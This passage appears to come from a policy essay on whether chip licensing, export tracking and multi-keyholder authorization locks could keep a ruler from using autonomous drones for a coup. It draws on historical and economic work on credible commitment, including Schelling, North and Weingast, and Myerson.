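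Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators gave several reasons for thinking no person chose the target. The drones had cameras but no antennas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report, adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The Ukrainians also said the computer was unencrypted, so they could see its stored terrain images and code showing which objects it had learned to attack.

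The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but not that it selected a target, because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio. The claim that it did select one depends on the code, which only one side in the war has described. Nvidia confirmed that the computers were its Jetson Orin from photographs of modules in two other drones that had failed to explode. According to Meduza, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone to Kramer more modestly as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

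The evidence about supply is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what the software decided. Nvidia told the Times that it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. The modules cost a few hundred dollars each, so enough for 500 drones would cost $150,000 at $300 apiece. Other Russian drones have reportedly used Jetsons too. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relays a Ukrainian general's earlier claim about one, and United24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson computer in a downed Geranium-2.

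So refusing to sell small chips to a government does not keep them out of its weapons. But the strike provides no evidence about licensing, because these modules had no off-switch. A smuggled chip that needed a monthly license would be useless to a buyer who could not get one.

The difficulty would be deciding who gets a license. Nvidia says the Jetson is for "students, developers and startups", and a licensing office could not investigate each of them. If the company sold a million modules a year, a ruler's front company would need licenses for only one in 2,000. Petrie suggests future licenses might allow a chip to run only approved models. That restriction could work for a chip made specially for weapons, but hobbyists would be unlikely to accept it on their chips, and the ruler could buy those instead.

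### Three rulers

An American president governs the country where the leading AI chips are designed. Foreign suppliers could stop deliveries of the newest chips, but the country already has many unlocked ones and can make processors good enough for drones. An American supplier could enforce the check if Congress required it and a body the president couldn't dismiss held the licensing key. Otherwise the president could pressure the supplier in the ways governments have already pressured AI companies. Designing a new chip without the security blocks might take years, but a factory could sooner go back to making the last design that didn't have them.

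A ruler who depends on imports is much more exposed. If the command model runs in a foreign data center, the supplier can cut off access within minutes, and large chips inside the country would stop working when their licenses ran out. Drone processors, however, are cheap enough to buy in advance. If manufacturers announced that all new chips would need licenses from 2032, an importing state could buy 10,000 unlocked processors before then for about $3 million. They would last five years if it replaced 2,000 drones a year, or five months in a war that destroyed 2,000 a month. Stockpiling wouldn't help if the chips already required licenses, so the check has to be in the chips before the ruler starts buying them.

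China is the main example of a state whose own chip industry is behind. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington lets Nvidia sell China its H200 chips case by case, but not the newer Blackwell generation. China also has reasons to limit its purchases. The Washington Examiner cites a Reuters report that Beijing let three of its largest technology companies buy H200s while trying to balance its need for AI against the growth of domestic chipmakers.

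An outdated chip is less of a handicap in a drone than in a data center. Suppose a domestic processor is three generations behind the best foreign one, and each generation doubled the speed. If the foreign chip could analyze 30 images a second, the domestic one could analyze about four. A drone flying at 30 meters a second would then travel about eight meters between images instead of one. It might miss a moving truck, but it could probably still hit a building, and engineers could speed up the analysis by using a smaller model. To run a command model, the state could use eight times as many chips and pay for the extra electricity. A foreign supplier therefore has little leverage over this ruler, and a domestic supplier can refuse only if the law protects it.

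| Ruler | Could a foreign supplier enforce a check? | Could a domestic supplier? | Effect of stockpiles and smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts leading designers or factories | Only on the newest chips, and slowly | Yes, if someone independent of the ruler holds the licensing key | Many unlocked chips are already in the country |
| Depends on imports | Yes for a command model, doubtful for drones | No | A few million dollars buys years of drone processors |
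| Has an industry a few generations behind | Hardly | Only with legal protection from the ruler | Mostly useful for command models |

### What American law requires of chips

As of December 8, 2026, American law did not require chips to report their location, let alone stop working without a license, but Congress was close to requiring location reporting. That day a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which the House had not yet voted on. According to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, the bill would make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling, give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. A former White House official told them that it would also ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and require a license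 for remote access to AI chips.

The tracking rules come from the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several permitted methods, including on-site audits, certifications by American companies, and location checks in which a chip responds to a trusted server. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and let it choose among the methods. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so the people being inspected could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrived.

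Chipmakers have given different accounts of whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia also announced a tool in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. Foster's account is secondhand, and Nvidia put nothing in writing, but the tool makes his account more believable.

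None of this would restrain an American president. The March text covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not apply to a drone built in the United States for the American armed forces. The Commerce Department, which would choose the methods, answers to the president. Even abroad, the rules cover the most advanced chips, which probably excludes a module sold to students for a few hundred dollars. A location check also shows only where a chip is.

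The provision on congressional power over exports is more relevant, because it would put part of the chip supply under a body the president does not command. Congress could in principle do the same for chips in American weapons, but the reported measures are about China.

The ban on Blackwell sales could even work against a licensing scheme. A supplier can't enforce its check in another country through chips it refuses to sell there, and the refusal gives that country another reason to develop its own. Selling licensed chips might keep a foreign ruler dependent for longer. But Washington wants to slow China's AI development, and a ban may still be better for that.

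### A veto held abroad

The strongest political objection to foreign enforcement is that it replaces one dangerous veto with another. If a company in another country renews the licenses, that company's government can disarm the buyer in the middle of a war by forbidding renewal, or threaten to do so in a trade dispute. The White House has already told American agencies to prevent any vendor or adversary from disabling AI that their forces depend on, and other governments will probably want the same. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that Beijing denounced the American chip bills in July as a threat to global supply chains. Beijing was objecting to losing access to chips, and it would presumably object more strongly to an off-switch in chips that China had already bought.

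A legislature would have to weigh this risk against the risk from its own ruler. If it expects a 10 percent chance of war over the next decade, and a 20 percent chance that the supplier would stop renewing licenses if war came, the foreign veto has a 2 percent chance of disarming the country when it needs its army. If there is a 5 percent chance that a ruler will attempt a coup, and the veto would stop 40 percent of attempts, it also has a 2 percent chance of preventing one. A country with a hostile neighbor and stable courts should refuse the arrangement. One with peaceful borders and a history of coups might reasonably accept it, but its present ruler would have to agree to buy the chips.

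A state already at war will almost certainly refuse chips that need licenses, because it can't accept even a small chance that its drones will stop working. Radio jamming, which makes any authorization check unpopular with commanders, also makes licenses hard to deliver. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, with new ones delivered by satellite or on physical storage devices if the network fails. This would help against enemy interference, but the drones would still stop if the supplier decided not to renew their licenses.

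A state could avoid the foreign veto by having a foreign factory make the chips while its own keyholders issue the licenses. The factory would build the keyholders' public key into the circuits and have no further role. The supplier's government could then refuse to sell more chips, but it could not switch off the ones it had sold. The ruler could order a domestic factory to leave out the check, but not a foreign one.

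This is probably the best use of chip supply for restraining a ruler, but it requires more trust and cooperation than it first appears. The buyer's inspectors would have to make sure the factory had not added a second key for its own government. Building a different key into the circuits for each country would be expensive, but Petrie warns that writing keys into finished chips makes it easier for someone to insert the wrong ones. The factory would also have to refuse the ruler's later orders for unlocked chips, as would every other company that makes a processor good enough for a drone.

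## Whether rulers can bind themselves

A foreign factory can build the keyholders' public key into a state's chips only if the present ruler agrees to buy them. Most other arrangements need the ruler's consent too, since, as Torges notes, commanders typically have to agree to checks on their own orders. A ruler who consents promises not to use the drones without the quorum's approval and not to remove the quorum later. That promise is credible only if breaking it would be impossible or would leave the ruler worse off, but a ruler who can install a constraint can often remove it.

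### How people tie their own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why someone might gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

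The bet works because the seller can see it and the buyer can't undo it. But Schelling noticed that the seller could offer the third person a modest sum to cancel it. Betting with many people would make this harder, because somebody would have to bring them all into the negotiation. In a quorum, the keyholders play the third person's role, and a ruler who wants to be released has to win over three of them instead of one.

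If no court will enforce a promise, the parties can sometimes change the physical situation instead. Schelling suggested that if two countries agree not to use an island for military purposes, they may have to destroy its usefulness. A lock on drones is a similar measure, except that locked drones, unlike the island, can be replaced with new ones from a factory.

"Ulysses Revisited," the opening chapter of political theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), describes how people bind themselves by removing options, making them harder to choose, or delaying access to them. Destroying every readable copy of a targeting model would remove an option. Most authorization checks only hinder and delay a ruler who has laboratories and factories.

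Elster's titles refer to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* quotes the philosopher Spinoza's use of the story. Spinoza wrote that kings usually tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law, so a judge who refuses such a command is still obeying the king.

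Ulysses gave his crew two contradictory orders, and Pelc (2026), in another essay called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how they knew which one to trust. Keyholders would face the same question if a ruler who had agreed to the quorum in peacetime demanded its removal in a war. They would not always be right to refuse. Spinoza's example of a law that even a king could not repeal comes from the Book of Daniel, in which officials trick a Persian king into signing an irrevocable decree and he then has to throw his favorite adviser to the lions.

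Elster had once treated constitutions as a form of self-binding, but by 2000 he had two doubts. The people who write a constitution often want to bind their rivals and successors, not themselves. And a society has no one outside it to enforce the limits it sets, so it may be able to undo them. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on this debate, calls these the "binding-others problem" and the "non-bindingness problem", and argues that both rest on a confused idea of commitment. The first is hardly an objection to an authorization check, because a check that binds only the next ruler is still useful, but the second is serious. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, asks what could enforce constitutional limits when a popular president finds them inconvenient.

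### How limits made the English Crown richer

England after 1688 is the standard example of a government that gained by being bound. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how badly its kings had treated lenders before then. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid that year's interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal every year. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624, and repaid the loan only in 1628. By the 1630s it could not borrow in London or abroad.

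In the revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William III and his wife Mary. The king now needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of loans, and could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. Government debt rose from about £1 million (2 or 3 percent of national income) in 1688 to £16.7 million (about 40 percent) in 1697, and was £54 million by 1720. The government paid 14 percent interest on its first long-term loans in 1693 and 1694, but only 3 percent in the 1730s. The Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* argues that by accepting these limits, the Crown became far more capable of pursuing its goals, including winning wars with France.

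A king bound only by his reputation would have been less reliable. Suppose repaying lenders is worth 10 a year to him and defaulting would gain him 50 at once. If he has a 90 percent chance of keeping his throne each year, the future benefits of repaying are worth 90, so he pays. If a war cuts that chance to 50 percent, they are worth only 10, so he defaults. North and Weingast argue that this is why rulers often broke agreements under the strain of major wars, and that institutions are needed to bind rulers when reputation fails. A president who expects prison after losing office also has little to gain later from keeping his word.

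They give two reasons why the king kept to the new arrangements. He faced a credible threat of removal, since the English had executed one king in 1649 and driven out another in 1688. Parliament also gave him enough tax revenue to govern and to fight France, so he had less need to cheat.

Historians have questioned how much of the borrowing these limits explain. North and Weingast concede that the late Stuarts could raise substantial sums, since Charles II defaulted on over £1 million of debt in 1672, and that war was the immediate reason for the surge in spending. Gregory Clark found in 1996 that the revolution had no visible effect on returns on private land and loans. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh pointed out in 2006 that the government's interest rates stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution. David Stasavage argued that lenders' confidence depended on which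 party was in power, and was greater under the Whigs, who had closer ties to them.

These criticisms make England a poor example of a law that earned trust as soon as Parliament passed it. But Stasavage's point strengthens the parallel with a quorum. Although Parliament had its veto throughout the period, the veto reassured lenders most when people who shared their interests controlled Parliament. A rule that three of five keyholders must approve would likewise do little to restrain a ruler whose friends held three of the keys.

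### Why an autocrat might want supporters who can overthrow him

A ruler without a parliament has a similar problem with the people who put him in power. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models a leader who needs captains to defeat his rivals and promises them a share of the revenue. After the victory, he would rather keep it all. The captains foresee this, so a leader nobody can punish will struggle to recruit them.

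In the model, an island yields an income R each year to its ruler, and challengers arrive at random, on average λ times a year. A leader with n captains defeats a rival with m captains with probability

p = nˢ / (nˢ + mˢ)

where s measures how much a larger force helps. Each battle costs a captain c, and everyone discounts future income at a rate δ. A captain will fight only if the leader pays at least

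Y = c(δ + λ) / p

a year while in power. Myerson works through an example with R = 90, c = 5, δ = 0.05, s = 1.5 and λ = 0.2, which means a challenger about every five years. If both sides have 30 captains, p is 0.5 and each captain must receive 5 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 2.5. The leader pays out 75 of his 90 and keeps 15. Allowing for the battles he may lose, ruling on these terms is worth 15 / (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 100 to him. If he pays nobody, he keeps the whole 90 until the next challenger overthrows him, which is worth 90 / 0.25 = 360.

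He will therefore cheat unless the captains can do more than stay at home during the next battle. Myerson's solution is a court, where the captains meet and learn whether the leader has cheated any of them. In a weak court they can only refuse to fight for him next time, so cheating is still worth 360. In a strong court they can depose him at once, so cheating is worth nothing and his promise is credible. The leader himself is better off if his supporters can overthrow him. Before the first battle, a strong court gives him an even chance of winning something worth 100, while without one he would get no captains and have no chance against the same rival.

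Myerson thinks formal constitutions may depend on the same relationship. A leader who has sworn to uphold one may fear breaking it because his supporters would take it as a sign that he would cheat them too. Removing an authorization check could alarm a ruler's generals for this reason, even if they did not care about the legislature.

### Why the ruler cannot simply sell the power

If sole command of the drones harms other people more than it benefits the ruler, they could in principle pay the ruler to give it up. If it is worth 20 to the ruler and does 50 worth of harm to everyone else, a payment of 30 would leave both sides better off. The political Coase theorem holds that political bargaining will reach such efficient outcomes, and Daron Acemoglu explained in 2003 why it fails. No one can force the ruler to keep the agreement the way a court can enforce a contract between two companies.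 The ruler could take the 30 and build new drones the next year.

Paying in installments doesn't solve the problem, because a ruler who has really given up the power to coerce people can't make them pay the later installments or keep a promise not to prosecute. Both sides may therefore want the bargain and still fail to reach it. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment by Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them required a shift in political power. A lock might be one such way if it enforced the bargain without a court.

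### What automation takes away

The constraints on the English Crown and on Myerson's leader hold because other people can retaliate. Parliament could withhold taxes, and captains could change sides. Officials can constrain a ruler more quietly. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that administrators who fear punishment after a ruler falls will put less effort into illegal policies, and that the ruler may then prefer a legal policy they will carry out properly. This protection disappears if drones replace the officials, because the threat of a future trial cannot deter a drone.

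Suppose, going beyond Myerson's model, that drones defeat every challenger without any captains. In his example, a ruler who kept paying the 30 captains would have 15 a year permanently, worth 15 / 0.05 = 300. A ruler who stopped paying them would have 90 a year, worth 1,800.

| What the captains can do if cheated | Value of keeping the promise | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to fight next time | 100 | 360 |
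| Depose the leader at once | 100 | 0 |
| Nothing, because drones have replaced them | 300 | 1,800 |

Rulers have previously turned on people they no longer needed. North and Weingast cite research on medieval kings, who mostly honored their debts but made several major repudiations after finding a new and usually larger source of money. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants began doing business on a larger scale. Soldiers whom drones can replace are in a similar position.

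A technical lock cannot punish a ruler, so it cannot replace the power to retaliate. It can preserve that power for a time, because a ruler whose drones are locked still needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. But the ruler chooses when to start breaking the lock. Suppose a state has 100,000 soldiers, retires 20 percent of those remaining each year as drones arrive, and needs 40,000 to stop a coup. It will have about 41,000 after four years and 33,000 after five. A ruler who waits until the fifth year can spend 18 months breaking the lock, even in public, without facing an army large enough to stop the coup. A state that relies on the lock should therefore set a legal minimum for the size of its human forces, as well as for the number of keyholders.

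### Before the force exists and after

Before anyone has built the drones, the ruler needs a legislature to pay for them, companies to make them and officers to test them. Each can demand an authorization lock in return for its help, much as Parliament demanded a say in government in return for taxes. Once the drones work, the ruler needs that help much less.

English history offers a second reason to act early. In 1641 Parliament destroyed the central administration that had enforced the king's attempts to take property. North and Weingast argue that its absence later restrained Parliament as well as the Crown. People would have opposed rebuilding even a small version, because they expected it to grow. Opponents of an unlocked drone force may likewise find it easier to stop the first hundred drones than to put locks on 10,000.

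The ruler's own supporters also have a selfish reason to demand a lock. Forethought points out that after a coup a ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI. Officers and engineers who foresee this should ask, as Myerson's captains do, what will make the leader need them after the victory. Myerson regards tyrants who abused their own courtiers, such as Stalin, as exceptional cases in which early supporters misjudged their leader, but one such misjudgment is enough to let a ruler build an automated force.

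Fast automation makes these promises harder to believe. If generals expect to lose most of their influence within two years, they have little reason to trust a president's assurance about how the state will treat them in five. Some might act against the president while they still can, even if the president has no plan to abuse the drones. A lock that visibly kept the generals necessary for longer might therefore also protect an honest president.

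### Whether uncertain leaders would agree early

Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections "from behind the veil of ignorance", meaning before they know who will be able to seize power. Suppose several leaders are negotiating, and exactly one of them will eventually command the drones. A leader with a chance q of being that person would gain G from unchecked command and would lose L if a rival had it. The leader should accept a check if

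(1 − q) × L > q × G

If winning is as good as losing is bad, any leader whose chance of winning is below 50 percent should agree. Five evenly matched leaders each have a 20 percent chance, so all five should agree. If losing means prison or death and is three times as bad as winning is good, even a leader with a 70 percent chance should agree.

The argument is sound, but it depends on conditions that may not last. An incumbent who already commands the armed forces and expects to stay in power has little uncertainty about who will control the drones, and the same is true of the head of a company with a long technical lead. As the drones come closer to working, it becomes clearer who will control them, and that person loses the reason to agree to a check. The others would then want the check more but be less able to insist on it.

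The check must also work well enough to justify the loss of military strength it causes. With five equal leaders and gains and losses of 100, a perfect check is worth 80 − 20 = 60 to each leader. If it would stop only one attempt in ten, it is worth 6. All five would then refuse it if each expected to lose military strength worth 10. Weak locks might therefore undermine the political agreement that was meant to compensate for them.

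Elections create the most useful kind of uncertainty about who will command the drones. A president in the last months of a final term has almost no chance of lawfully commanding them the following year and may dislike the person who will, which is good reason to bind the office. Such a president would be binding others, as Elster suspected constitution-makers of doing, and this may be more realistic than expecting rulers to bind themselves. But a successor can cancel an executive order on the first day, so the outgoing president would need a statute or drones already built with the lock.

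### What would make a lock credible

A ruler with factories can remove almost any authorization lock, unlike Schelling's buyer, who could not undo his bet. The lock must instead be slow to remove, and its removal must be public enough for courts, legislators or officers to respond before it is finished.

Somebody outside the ruler's control must then be able to act. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain autocrats only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and reduces the leader's discretion over power and resources. This suggests that a key alone gives its holder little power. A retired judge can refuse to approve an operation, but a legislative leader who controls the defense budget can also stop paying for the ruler's replacement drones. Keyholders with that much power might threaten the state themselves, which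 is a reason to choose them from rival institutions.

Keyholders who can't prove how they voted are harder to bribe or threaten. Schelling made this point about the secret ballot, which protects voters by leaving them unable to prove whom they voted for. A quorum could work the same way if the system revealed only the result. If unlocking the drones required three of five votes and they stayed locked, the ruler would know that at least three keyholders had refused, but not which ones. This would not help if the ruler's guards could watch the keyholders vote. Secrecy would also prevent the public from holding a keyholder responsible for approving a massacre.

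The penalty for removing the check should start small. Schelling observed that people may not believe a threat of drastic punishment that would also hurt whoever imposes it, and recommended dividing the punishment into steps. Few legislators would remove a president for exempting 20 drones from the quorum. A law that automatically withheld funding for 200 new drones for every 20 exempted would be easier to carry out, and the president would learn early that the legislature would enforce the penalty.

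A ruler should also gain something by staying bound, as William III did when Parliament funded his war. A legislature could fund only locked drones, and allies could share intelligence only with states that allowed inspections. But William could not collect the taxes that paid for the war without Parliament. If a ruler could use unlocked drones to collect taxes by force, the legislature's money would no longer be a reason to keep the lock.
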